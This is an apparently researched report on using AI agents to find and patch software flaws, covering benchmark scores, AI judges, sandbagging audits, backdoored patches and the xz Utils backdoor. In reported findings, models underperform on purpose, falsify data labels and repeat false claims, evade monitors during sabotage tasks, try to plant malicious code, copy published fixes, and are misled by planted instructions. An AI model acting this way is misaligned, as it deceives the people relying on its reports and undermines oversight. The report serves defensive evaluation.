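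Al-Maamari (2026) studied 319 AI-written patches for 64 Java flaws and found that 24.8% were fully correct and 51.4% failed both the security and function tests. 1Password expected a success rate above 67% on very recent flaws but found an average of 26%. It counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known route to exploiting the flaw.

Current agents do much better on CWE-bench, published in November 2026. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues planted new flaws in real open-source projects to make 250 tasks, covering 185 types of weakness in eight languages. An agent receives the code and a description of what the system must protect, but isn't told how many flaws there are, what kind they are or where they are. It has an hour and no internet access. A patch succeeds only if it blocks the exploits and the functional tests still pass.

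Claude Opus 5.5 passed 67.1% of attempts, and Meta's Muse Wonder, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored within three percentage points of it. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash passed 57.6% at an average of 4 cents per attempt, compared with $1.85 for Opus. Twenty of the tasks were not solved by any agent.

Given four attempts at each task, Opus solved 79.2% of tasks at least once. That figure is useful to an organisation whose tests can identify the successful attempt. Without such tests, the owner has no reliable way to choose among the four patches. Opus passed all four times on 132 tasks, or 53%, which may be a better guide for a team that plans to accept the agent's first patch.

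Results look better still when the agent doesn't have to find the flaw. On *PatchEval-Verified*, GPT-5.6 Sol repaired 193 of 230 known flaws, or 83.9%. PatchEval describes the flaw to the agent. Developers had already published fixes for these flaws, some of them years ago, so models may have seen the fixes in training. Le and colleagues also saw agents with internet access look up a bug's number and copy the published fix, which doesn't show much about how an agent would handle a flaw nobody has fixed.

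### Using AI to judge patches

Reading every patch is slow, so some teams ask another model to decide whether a patch is correct. According to Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues, *Fixing, Breaking, or Faking It?* (Deininger and Slany, 2026) tested AI-written patches in JavaScript, Python, Go and Java and found that AI judges could agree with one another while disagreeing with tests that ran the code. Models that approve the same patch may share a mistake, so their agreement is weak evidence that the patch works.

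Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2025) also tried an AI judge in *PatchEval* and found it unreliable. Comparing a patch with the developers' version is not a safe substitute, because a similar-looking patch can leave the flaw open and a very different one can close it.

AI judges are more useful for raising objections. While building CWE-bench, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues had panels of AI judges examine patches, and people reviewed the cases where the judges and the tests disagreed. Some objections exposed incomplete repairs that the tests had accepted, so the researchers added tests to catch them. Other objections were wrong, so the researchers corrected the judges' instructions. The final scores come only from the tests. *Towards A Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2026) also keeps people involved in evaluating patches, but for software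 repair in general.

### How often human patches fail

Human developers write incomplete patches too. In CyberGym, agents try to reproduce 1,507 historical flaws, almost all of which Google's OSS-Fuzz service had found and later confirmed as fixed. The agents' inputs also caused 759 crashes in versions that the developers had already patched. Wang and colleagues compared these crashes with the original ones and inspected the closest matches by hand. They report 17 inadequate patches in their introduction but 18, across 15 projects, in their abstract and results section. One of the inadequately patched flaws was still present in its project's latest version.

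Like many AI-written patches, these had passed a basic check that the original input no longer caused a crash. Seventeen or 18 out of 1,507 is about 1%, but this is a minimum. The researchers found the bad patches by accident, using agents that reproduced at most about a fifth of the flaws, so most of the human patches had hardly been tested.

That 1% can't fairly be compared with the 38% and 46% that reviewers rejected from the two basic agents, because people read every patch from those agents that passed. A fair comparison would give the same reviewers human and AI patches for the same flaws without telling them who wrote each one. Vul4Py can't provide this comparison because its reviewers treated the developers' patch as the correct answer. If that patch was incomplete, an AI patch with the same gap would have counted as a success. An organisation with a probing agent can at least look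 for such gaps in its own software by having the agent try new inputs against flaws the organisation believes it fixed years ago.

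## Checking whether an agent has held back what it can find

An agent's owner can test the flaws it reports, but a report of "no flaws found" gives the owner nothing to test. The code may be sound, the agent may have missed something, or it may be sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming. A sandbagging agent might recognise a flaw and leave it out of the report, or search less thoroughly than it can.

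### Why an agent misses a flaw

Four more ordinary problems can produce the same empty report.

| Reason for the miss | What would usually change the result |
|---|---|
| The model lacks the ability | A more capable model |
| The model refuses part of the work | An access tier that permits the work |
| The run has too little time or computing power | A longer run |
| The agent has poor tools | A copy of the program that builds and runs, or a better debugger |
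| The model is sandbagging | Hard to predict, since the model already had what it needed |

A company that blames an empty report on a lack of time may pay for longer scans when the problem is that the program never started properly in the sandbox. If the model was sandbagging, longer scans might not help either, and the company would have to recheck everything that model had cleared. A company that accepts the empty report as accurate may release the software with the flaw still in it.

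Refusals are the easiest of these to spot if somebody reads the log. Otherwise, software that gathers results from many agents could record a refusal as finding zero flaws. Refusals can also hide much of an agent's ability. GPT-6 Astra scored 63% on a 60-question biology test, or 90% when OpenAI counted refusals and cautious partial answers as correct. Its real ability lies somewhere between those scores.

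Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) warn in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that training a model not to refuse could lead it to underperform without saying so instead of refusing openly. They did not observe this. It would matter most for models such as GPT-5.6-Cyber, which developers train to refuse less.

Showing that an agent lacks an ability is harder than showing that it has one, because a longer run or better tools might reveal more ability. For this reason, OpenAI treats its test scores as lower bounds. It also says that a model's actions alone may not be enough to tell whether a poor result was intentional.

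### What developers have reported

OpenAI reported in September 2026 that Astra, when instructed to underperform in tests, could do so without being detected. Because Astra was following instructions, this is not evidence that it habitually holds back in security work. OpenAI also measured the ability on multiple-choice questions and coding tasks that did not involve searching for flaws.

The ability still matters to defenders, because the instruction might come from an outsider, like the planted comment that told the payroll company's agent to report a library as safe. Astra resists such prompt injections better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for this weakness, tried 1,810 attacks and estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed at least once in 8.5% of scenarios against Astra, compared with 27.0% against Sol. Those attacks aimed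 at harms such as data theft and unauthorised payments, so the figures may not apply to an instruction to leave something out of a report.

No developer seems to have reported a model sandbagging on security tasks without being told to. Anthropic has looked for sandbagging since at least April 2026, when its system card for Claude Mythos Preview included a section on the subject. In September, Anthropic said its monitoring had not found any instances. That statement covers its models' work in general, and monitoring might miss a model that underperformed skilfully.

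In a related test that did not involve security, the outside evaluator Apollo Research gave Astra and Sol a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models. According to OpenAI, Sol falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs and Astra in 17 of 10,000. In some runs Astra also repeated its false claims when questioned afterwards. When the prompt explained how inaccurate data would harm the welfare of models, Astra falsified nothing in 20,000 runs. These models therefore sometimes falsify work they could have done correctly, but the subject of the task may have influenced them, and they have no obvious reason to do the same when searching for software flaws.

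### Audits of models trained to sandbag

Researchers can't easily measure how well they detect sandbagging in ordinary models, because they don't know which models are doing it. Taylor and colleagues, from AISI, Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI, therefore made their own sandbagging models. One team prepared five models, two of which did worse on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. With the password, a sandbagging model had to score at least ten percentage points higher on at least one test, which proved that it had the ability it was hiding. The other three models performed normally. The team could give any of the five harmless quirks to confuse the investigators.

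A second team of three or four people had to identify the sandbaggers. They had practised on five simpler models, where reading transcripts and varying the prompts mostly worked, though they missed one sandbagger. In the real exercise they had 160 person-hours and could also use probes to look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. They classified one of the five models correctly. They missed one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly labelled all three normal models as sandbaggers.

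They then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models further. This time they caught the sandbagger they had missed, but still classified only two of the five models correctly. Calling every model a sandbagger would also have gotten two right, and calling every model honest would have gotten three.

The further training was more useful than this score suggests. After training on a single correct answer to a test question, every sandbagging model returned to full performance on that test. But the same training sometimes raised normal models' scores too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been holding back. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use such training to remove any sandbagging, whether or not they can detect it.

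An organisation that rents a model usually can't retrain it, although one that runs an open-weight model can. It is also unclear how well retraining would restore a model's ability to find flaws. The audit used tests with clear correct answers, while a search for unknown flaws is open-ended, and a model locked with a password may be easier to restore than one that holds back for reasons of its own. On the other hand, the audit's sandbaggers had no need to reason about underperforming, because the team had trained them directly to do it. A model that wrote out its plan might be easier to catch. The audit covered only ten models and one team of investigators, so it can't provide a general detection rate.

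### Planted flaws and old versions

An organisation can check an agent by giving it code whose flaws are already known, without examining the underlying model. One way is to plant synthetic vulnerabilities in a copy of the program and count how many the agent finds. A low count shows that something is wrong but not why. The finalists in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, for instance, together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws, and ordinary limits on skill and time are enough to explain the misses.

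Planting more flaws makes bad luck a less likely explanation for a low score. Suppose an agent normally finds 80% of flaws of a certain difficulty, with its success on each independent of the others. Through bad luck alone, it will find two or fewer of five planted flaws about 6% of the time, but ten or fewer of 20 only about 0.3% of the time. A drop of that size in the larger test is worth investigating, starting with the log, the time limit and the tools.

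Finding many of the planted flaws is reassuring only about similar flaws. An agent might find every missing length check and still miss, or withhold, a subtle mistake in how a program decides who may log in.

The company can also have the agent scan an old version of the program with flaws that its engineers have since fixed. These are real mistakes, so nobody has to invent convincing ones, and the records of the fixes show which flaws the agent should find. Flaws that the company found privately and never published make the best test, because the model is unlikely to have seen them in training. The agent must not have access to later versions of the program.

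### Repeat runs and second opinions

Language models' results vary from one run to the next, so repeating a scan helps show whether a miss was bad luck. If an agent has a 30% chance of finding a particular flaw in each run, one run will miss it 70% of the time, but five runs will all miss it only about 17% of the time. In one scanning procedure that Guillardoy and Nickels describe, Okta's system identifies code that the first search covered poorly and searches it again, up to three times.

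Repeating the search is much less useful against sandbagging, because a model that always withholds a certain kind of flaw will also withhold it in the fifth run. The company needs a searcher that is unlikely to share the first model's reasons for missing the flaw, and the most obvious choice is a model from a different developer.

Okta did this when it scanned hundreds of repositories with both Mythos Preview and a preview of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Cyber. It ran each model through four procedures, and different sequences of steps tended to turn up different types of flaw. A model can therefore miss a flaw in one procedure and find it in another without holding anything back. The approach also produced more duplicates, probably more false alarms, and many weeks of work for the engineers who checked the results. Okta's experience supports using two models, but Okta did not publish how many flaws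 only one of them found, so we can't tell from it how much the second model adds.

If one model finds 30 real flaws and another had reported only 20 of them, the second failed to report at least ten. To find out why, the company could direct the second model to the code containing the unreported flaws and ask again. If it still failed, the likely explanation would be a lack of ability or poor tools. If it succeeded, it had the ability, but that would not prove sandbagging, because the pointer itself may have helped. At Okta, agents did better when an expert directed them to risky areas such as complicated login procedures, because they no longer had to find those areas in a large codebase.

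Conventional tools provide a more independent comparison. A fuzzer has no model that could withhold a crash, and one confirmed crash disproves an agent's report of no flaws. A fuzzer finding nothing does little to confirm that report, because fuzzers miss many flaws. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, ordinary fuzzing missed almost half of DARPA's planted flaws. Scanners that look for known patterns in code are similarly limited because they report only the kinds of mistake they have rules for.

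Human testers are slower, but they can follow leads the agent dropped. Okta's agents often reported something that was not a flaw as described, but an expert who pursued the lead sometimes found a real flaw nearby. Session recordings like Okta's also help, and the most useful thing a company worried about withheld findings can look for in them is a promising lead that never reached the final report.

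This works only if the model's written reasoning mentions the lead. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that let overseers monitor AI systems are weakening. OpenAI similarly found that Astra tends to write shorter reasoning than Sol, with less of the evidence a monitor needs. A clean recording is therefore weaker evidence than it would have been with earlier models.

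### Models that suspect a test

A model may also recognise a planted flaw, which might look out of place beside the surrounding code or resemble a textbook exercise. The model might then search harder than it does in ordinary work, and the company would learn little from the score about the model's normal scans.

Models suspect tests in other settings. UK AISI found that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended, in 96% of cases. This need not change what a model does, but Anthropic measured something closer to an effect by using tools that read a model's internal state. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that a second model scored each transcript from Anthropic's behaviour tests. A score of 6 or more out of 10 meant that awareness of being tested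 was connected to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored this high in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

cheema complains that Anthropic hardly estimates whether this awareness makes the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The complaint is fair, because without that estimate a reader can't correct the test results in either direction. Apollo Research drew a cautious conclusion from the same problem. Astra voiced awareness of being tested in 41% of Apollo's samples at its second-highest level of reasoning effort and 51% at the highest, and Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

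Models seem much less likely to suspect a test when they are given ordinary work. When OpenAI replayed its staff's past coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of them and Sol's in 2.8%. The rate was 0.76% in the original sessions, where a mixture of models did real work. A flaw planted in a routine scan may therefore raise less suspicion than a staged moral dilemma, but none of these figures measures how often models recognise planted flaws.

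Developers mostly worry that a model will do worse when it suspects a test, leading them to underestimate its dangerous abilities. Taylor and colleagues designed their audit with that danger in mind. A company that relies on an agent to find flaws has more to fear from the opposite pattern, because an agent that finds every planted flaw but holds back during ordinary scans would pass the known-answer test.

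A model can also be wrong about whether it is in a test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the AISI exercise in which Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in a real project. The model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. So if an agent identifies a planted flaw in its notes but leaves it out of the report, its owner should not excuse the omission on the grounds that the agent thought the flaw was part of a test.

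A company can compare two models on its real code without adding artificial flaws, which the models might recognise as planted. The comparison usually won't show why one model missed a flaw that the other reported, but the company can fix the flaw anyway.

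## Checking that a patch adds no hidden flaw

A patching agent can fix one flaw and introduce another. The new flaw may be an accident or a backdoor, which is a flaw or hidden function that someone puts into software on purpose to use later. A missing check looks the same in the code either way, so an engineer who finds one usually can't tell from the patch alone whether it was left out on purpose. If it was an accident, the engineer can simply correct the patch, but if it was deliberate, someone has to recheck every other patch from the same source.

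### Four possible causes

When a patch adds a hidden flaw, the most common cause is probably an honest mistake by an agent trying to write a good patch. Researchers have measured how often this happens many times, with results ranging from well under 1% of fixes to most of the code tested.

An agent may also write an insecure patch because of something it read. *How Safe Are AI-Generated Patches?* (Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee, 2025) mentions experiments in which hostile bug reports led repair agents to produce working but insecure patches, though these experiments used fairly small sets of bugs. There seems to be no public report of this happening to a real project.

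Someone may have tampered with the model during training. In *Sleeper Agents*, published in January 2024, researchers from Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to write secure code normally but insert flaws when the prompt contained a particular cue. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Chu describes a 2025 benchmark, BackdoorLLM, that covers eight ways of planting hidden behaviour in a model. But only six of the 116 papers in Chu's survey fall into the category that includes such attacks. Nobody seems to have reported a tampered model writing flaws into real software. The risk is probably greatest for organisations that download open-weight models from somewhere other than the original developer, since anyone can retrain and republish these models.

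Finally, a model might plant a flaw to pursue its own aims. Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 lists "code backdoors to help future misaligned models" among the ways the model could cause serious harm, and its report on Claude Mythos Preview keeps the item. The main worry there seems to be code that affects later AI models, more than patches to a customer's website. METR (2026), which reviewed the Opus report in February, explains that Anthropic names the factors that reduce each risk and estimates how strong they are. The conclusion therefore depends partly on judgment, and it can quickly go out of date. The August 2026 edition disclosed a model more capable than Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

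OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers asked it to do certain sabotage tasks. This is only weak evidence of what the model would do unasked. In September, OpenAI added a caution to Astra's system card that observing no failures does not show that the model is reliable in other settings.

In the closest public case, the Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project during the AISI exercise. It was pursuing a goal its testers had set, so the case doesn't show that it had aims of its own.

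### The xz Utils backdoor

One or more people using the name Jia Tan planted the best-known recent backdoor in open-source software. It was in xz Utils, a free data-compression package found on many Linux systems. Jia Tan began contributing by late 2021 and built trust through about two years of work. In summer 2022, Jia Tan and two other apparently invented people pressed the project's founder, Lasse Collin, to hand it over, according to sec.today's *Social engineering for open-source supply chain attack profit*. Jia Tan eventually became co-maintainer and, as The Intercept (2024) reports, could then add code without anyone's approval.

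Two versions of xz Utils released in early 2024 contained the backdoor, which would have let an attacker run any code on an affected machine through its remote-login service. Andres Freund, a database developer, investigated why this service was using a surprising amount of processor time and published the cause on 29 March 2024. Duo, a security company, stresses that Freund found the backdoor by accident, not through any official review. By then it had reached mostly pre-release systems, according to a message from Freund quoted by TechTarget. LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure* concluded that the backdoor was apparently discovered before anyone could exploit it.

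According to a University of Calgary account, Jia Tan contributed 404 changes and 48,000 lines of code as co-maintainer, compared with 283 changes and 10,000 lines from Collin. The two made 96% of all contributions over the project's history. A rule that someone else must approve each change would therefore have left Collin to do nearly all the reviewing. An outside check had also come to depend on Jia Tan, because Google's OSS-Fuzz service replaced Collin with Jia Tan as its main contact for the project in 2023.

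An organisation could make a similar mistake by trusting an AI agent because it has produced several hundred good patches. That record is fair evidence that the agent isn't careless, since a careless agent would probably have made some mistakes by then. It is much weaker evidence that the agent won't add a flaw on purpose, because an attacker can build a good record as part of the attack, as Jia Tan did.

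### How often AI-written code adds a flaw

Sajadi and colleagues come closest to what a patching team needs to know, because they looked for new flaws in fixes. They compared developers' fixes for reported issues in popular Python projects with AI-written fixes. They counted a new flaw only if it was in a file that at least two of three scanning tools had flagged and a person confirmed it. Llama 3.3, an open-weight model from 2024, added 135 flaws across about 21,000 issues, while the developers added 12.

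On a smaller set of 2,294 issues, the developers' fixes added flaws in two cases. Four AI agents each added flaws in two to eleven cases, or at most about 0.5%. The true rates are probably higher, because the strict counting must have missed some flaws. But the agents were early ones that resolved only 22% to 34% of the issues, and maintainers would have rejected many of their patches anyway.

*The Quiet Contributions* (2026) found that 98.5% of the AI-written pull requests it examined that drew no discussion left the number of vulnerabilities in the project unchanged. This is a net figure, so a pull request that removed one flaw and added another would also count as unchanged.

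Results are much worse in tests built around code where security matters. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) contains 450 tasks made from 150 real vulnerabilities, with instructions that describe what the code should do and never mention security. Six recent models wrote working code for between 74% and 91% of the tasks, but the best, Claude Fable 5, wrote code that was both working and secure for only 25.1%. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier test of 186 tasks, in which 57% of the best agent's solutions worked and 11.8% were secure.

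Each of these tasks is based on code that human programmers had first written with a vulnerability, so those programmers would have scored zero on their first attempt. The tests therefore help show how agents handle code that is easy to get wrong, but they are a poor guide to how much of all AI-written code is insecure. Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) gives an average security pass rate of 56% for more than 100 models over four years, and 68% for the best of the 11 newest. Veracode sells code-scanning tools, and its figures, like those from the tests above, come from tasks chosen to test security.

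Coding agents are more likely to write a flaw when similar code in the project is already insecure. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) removed a piece of code from real C and C++ projects and asked agents to write it again. They prepared two versions of each project, which differed only in whether similar code elsewhere was secure. GPT-5.6 Sol avoided the known flaw in 91 of 100 attempts when the similar code was secure and in 42 of 100 when it wasn't. Across five models, the average gap was 35 percentage points.

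The effect was much smaller when agents wrote new web applications beside unrelated ones. Insecure neighbours lowered the share of new applications that were both correct and secure by 3.4 percentage points on average, and secure neighbours raised it by 4.4. Agents copy more from surrounding code when they have to understand it for the task, as they usually must when patching.

Instructions changed the gap in the C and C++ projects but did not close it. When Sun and colleagues warned agents against copying bugs, or reminded them to follow good security practice, gaps of 11 to 32 points remained. When they told agents to follow the project's conventions, the gaps grew to between 39 and 55 points. Many companies give their agents that instruction, which may be a bad one for code that already contains flaws. The study did not test repairs, though, and an agent fixing a known flaw may be less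 likely to repeat it.

### Safeguards before and after release

No study seems to have tested the usual safeguards against all four causes, so the judgments in the table are based on how each safeguard works. The table lists the safeguards in the order an organisation would use them.

| Safeguard | What it can catch | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Small change with stated reasons | Honest mistakes and some misled agents | A dishonest model can give a false reason |
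| Independent reviewer | Flaws from all four causes | The reviewer may share the author's model or have read the same misleading text |
| Comparison of behaviour before and after | Flaws from all four causes, if a tested input reveals a difference | Correct patches raise alarms too |
| Signed record of changes | Nothing at the time, but it helps establish the cause later | A signature identifies only the signer |
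| Reproducible build | Tampering after review, but no flaw in the source code itself | It doesn't test whether the source is safe |
| Staged release with rollback | Flaws from all four causes, if they cause visible trouble | Undoing a patch restores the old flaw |

Most security fixes can be small. Wu and colleagues deliberately favoured vulnerabilities with large fixes, yet the median fix in their collection changed 18 lines in one file. Sajadi and colleagues found that new flaws tended to come with broader changes. One agent, OpenHands, accounted for 44 of the confirmed flaws, and 35 of those came from three issues. Its patch for one of these issues was more than 500,000 lines long. A simple size limit would have stopped that patch before anybody had to read it.

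An agent's explanation of its code helps a reviewer see where the code came from. When Sun and colleagues asked agents to explain their flawed code, about three quarters of the answers said that it followed similar code elsewhere in the project, and that code had a similar flaw. Such an explanation gives the reviewer two places to check. Reviewers may make little use of this kind of information at present. In *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026) studied 675 AI-written submissions and found that the quality of the message describing a change had little effect on whether maintainers accepted it.

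An independent reviewer should be able to refuse a change, and its author should not be able to approve it alone. Rabbi and colleagues found that AI-written security changes introduced a small set of recurring weaknesses, including inputs that a program might run as commands and file paths that lead outside the intended folder. Reviewers can check every change for these weaknesses, which helps most with honest mistakes. If a bug report misled the agent that wrote the change, it helps if the reviewer works from the code and the confirmed flaw instead of that report.

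Automatic comparison can find changes that a reader overlooks. In *DeepDiff*, Sarker and Lahiri (2026) run the old and patched programs on inputs that did not crash the old one, and compare the values that each program writes as it runs. The patch should change the program's behavior only on the input that triggered the flaw. In one of their examples, a patch to smart-card software stopped the crash and passed the project's tests, but made the program reject every valid name. Comparing the two programs on any valid name exposes the problem.

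They tried this on 251 wrong patches and 134 correct ones. Running the patched programs on the extra inputs without comparing behaviour caught 6% of the wrong patches, while comparing it caught 64%. The comparison also raised false alarms on 18% of the correct patches, often because developers had meant to change how the program behaved. At that rate, 80 correct patches, about as many as Cloudflare's system proposes for one repository, would give an engineer about 14 false alarms to look into. Each alarm comes with the input that caused it, which makes it quicker to investigate.

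The comparison depends on good test inputs. It caught just 10% of the wrong patches when Sarker and Lahiri only altered the crashing input, without using a language model to suggest others. Comparing behaviour can reveal many flaws that simpler checks miss. In *PatchBench*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) report that the three best agents stopped the original crash in over 97% of tasks but solved only about half once the tests included more crashing inputs and a comparison with a correct fix. Neither study tested for backdoors. Sarker and Lahiri made their wrong patches by introducing small errors into developers' patches, so 64% is an estimate for accidental errors and may be far too high for deliberate flaws.

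A signed record shows which account made each change, but it can't show that the change is safe. Xygeni's *XZ Backdoor Attack* notes that Jia Tan's own account signed the bad xz releases. The record is useful once someone finds a flaw. If it also names the model version, the task and the documents the agent read, investigators can search those documents for misleading text. If they suspect the model, they can list every other patch it wrote. For xz, that meant two years of contributions from one person, and a busy agent could produce as much in a few days.

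Software has a reproducible build if independent parties can compile the same source code and get identical files. By comparing the files, they can confirm that the program users install was built from the source code that reviewers read. This protects against an attacker who breaks into the machine that compiles the program, but it doesn't reveal a flaw that an agent wrote into the source, because everyone would build the same flawed program.

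In a staged release, a small group of users gets the patch first, and the organisation can withdraw it if something goes wrong. The xz backdoor shows the benefit. Freund found it in a development version of Debian Linux, before the bad versions had spread to most of the widely used stable systems. But Freund noticed it only because it slowed the machine down, and a flaw without symptoms could pass through every stage. Users still waiting for the patch also remain exposed to the original flaw. If the organisation withdraws the patch, it needs another protection against that flaw, such as turning off the affected feature, until it has a better fix.

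### AI review of AI patches

Human reviewers can't keep up with the code that agents now write. Sun and colleagues cite a 2026 survey in which 68% of more than 15,000 professional developers used coding agents daily. They also cite Google's report that agents generate 75% of its new code. An AI reviewer can read every patch, including the dull ones that a tired engineer would skim.

Asking an agent whether its code contains bugs can reveal flaws that it did not mention. Sun and colleagues took code in which agents had reproduced a known flaw and asked the same agents, in the same conversation, whether it contained any bugs. The agents identified the flaw in 70% of cases on average, ranging from 64% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 76% for GPT-6 Astra. Before being asked, Opus 5.5 had warned of the flaw in 12% of cases and Astra in none.

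Sun and colleagues based their 70% figure only on agents whose code was flawed, so it can't show how often the same agents would report bugs in sound code. A reviewer that objects to everything would score 100% on this measure. They also didn't test a fresh copy of the model that hadn't seen the reasoning behind the code. It might be more critical, or it might find the same pattern in the surrounding code and accept it as the project's normal style.

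A second reviewer helps only by catching flaws the first one misses. Suppose agents write 1,000 flawed patches and one AI reviewer misses 30% of them, leaving 300. A second reviewer that also misses 30% would reduce that to about 90 if its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's, but all 300 would remain if it missed the same patches. Two copies of one model probably fall between these two cases, but there seems to be no published measurement of where.

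Choosing a reviewer from another developer should help, though perhaps less than one would hope when the flaw is an honest mistake. Sun and colleagues tested five models from three developers, and all five copied insecure patterns. The models had probably learned from much of the same public code.

The case for having a different model check the patch is stronger when a flaw may be deliberate. If a model planted the flaw, either because someone tampered with it or because it has aims of its own, a copy of that model might also let the flaw through.

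An organisation can get most of the benefit by letting AI reviewers block a patch but not approve one. If that leaves people too many patches to read, they should start with code that controls logins, permissions, encryption or the build process, because a hidden flaw there would help an attacker most.

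## Reading capture-the-flag and exploit test scores

An organisation choosing a model to find flaws or review patches will usually look first at published test scores. Developers and governments use the same scores to judge how dangerous a model is. Scores have risen rapidly since 2025, but tests with similar names can measure different skills, and two teams running the same test on the same model can get very different results.

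### What each kind of test measures

| Kind of test | What the agent receives | What counts as success | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag puzzles (Cybench) | A small system made for a contest | Submitting the secret string | Large codebases and messy real networks |
| Reproducing a known flaw (CyberGym) | Source code and a description of the flaw | An input that crashes the old version but not the fixed one | Finding the flaw, and turning the crash into an attack |
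| Exploiting a known flaw (ExploitGym, ExploitBench) | A program and information about its flaw | A working exploit | Finding the flaw, and reaching a victim's machine |
| Open-ended discovery (FrontierCyber) | A real product and a goal | Reaching the goal by any flaw | Staff who notice and respond |
| Simulated operations (CyScenarioBench) | A scenario with several stages | Completing the whole attack | Much of the variety of a real company's network |

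CyberGym draws on 188 software projects, but it covers only memory errors in C and C++ programs, because standard tools can detect those automatically. It therefore doesn't measure how well an agent spots other flaws, such as a missing check on who may delete a file. In the main version of the test, the agent gets a description that usually includes the flaw's approximate location and cause. Wang and colleagues also made a harder version without the description and two easier ones with more information. The easiest includes the developers' fix, which puts the agent in the position of an attacker studying a newly published patch.

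*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, May 2026) starts roughly where CyberGym stops. It contains 898 real flaws, 520 of them in ordinary programs, 185 in Chrome's V8 engine and 193 in the Linux kernel. The agent receives an input that triggers the flaw and has two hours to turn it into an exploit that runs code with privileges the agent should not have. It proves success by retrieving a secret string. A second agent then reads the record of the run to check that the first one used the intended flaw instead of an easier one nearby. The main results come from programs with their standard defences switched off. Switching the defences on cut the success rate substantially, though some exploits still worked.

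FrontierCyber, a test from the lab Irregular, comes closer to what an attacker does. It uses current products with no planted flaws, and the agent has to find its own way in.

### How far the scores have risen

OpenAI's score on capture-the-flag challenges rose from 27% with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November. The second model was built for long coding jobs, so the increase may come as much from its ability to keep working on a task as from knowledge of security. CyberGym scores rose even more. The best result in the original paper was 22.0%, from GPT-5, while Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* reports 85.6% for GPT-5.5-Cyber in June 2026 and 83.8% for Mythos 5. That 1.8-point gap is too small to show which of the two is better, especially if their developers ran them with different software.

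ExploitGym has produced the most confusing set of numbers.

| Model | ExploitGym score | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 17.5% (157 of 898) | The original paper, May 2026 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.4% (120 of 898) | The original paper, May 2026 |
| GPT-5.5 | 25.95% | Neowin, June 2026 |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 39.5% | Neowin, June 2026 |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | 32.1% | OpenAI, November 2026 |
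| GPT-6 Cyber | 48.5% | OpenAI, November 2026 |

GPT-5.5 appears twice, with one score nearly double the other. GPT-5.6-Cyber scored higher than its predecessor when OpenAI tested both in August, although comparing the fourth and fifth rows would suggest the opposite. By August, OpenAI was using a new internal version of the test, so its later scores belong to a separate series.

The last two rows are comparable because OpenAI published them together. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) points out that both come from OpenAI's own tests. If OpenAI ran all 898 cases, the newer model exploited about 147 more flaws than the older one, a large improvement for two models released three months apart.

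Even the original paper's totals don't show how results differ by target. Mythos Preview exploited 37 more flaws than GPT-5.5 overall but fewer in the Linux kernel (12 against 22). A company that mainly runs Linux servers might reasonably care more about the kernel result.

ExploitBench can no longer separate the strongest models. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 100% on the original test and 39.0% after OpenAI rebuilt it with flaws from the previous three months. Astra may have seen some of the original flaws in training, which would help explain the drop, but the newer flaws may also be harder. It isn't possible to tell from the two scores how much each factor contributed.

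The clearest recent comparison comes from outside OpenAI. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol attempted the same 226 FrontierCyber challenges.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |
| All | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |

Astra found and exploited several zero-days that Sol missed, including one in a widely used database. The difficulty labels are predictions that don't match the results well. Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. The score of zero at the top difficulty level is therefore weaker evidence of a ceiling than it looks. It may reflect a few unusually well-protected products, and a somewhat better model might solve several of them at once.

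Astra also raised the average success rate on CyScenarioBench from 27% to 59% and completed nine of the ten scenarios at least once. The number of scenarios completed at least once matters to an attacker who can keep trying, but the average success rate matters more to a company that wants an agent to finish a scheduled test.

### Attack and repair on the same code

None of these tests shows whether a model is better at attacking or defending, because they have no matching repair task. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tests both. It uses 25 real software systems with 40 flaws for which organisations had paid bounties of $10 to $30,485, and gives agents three jobs for each flaw.

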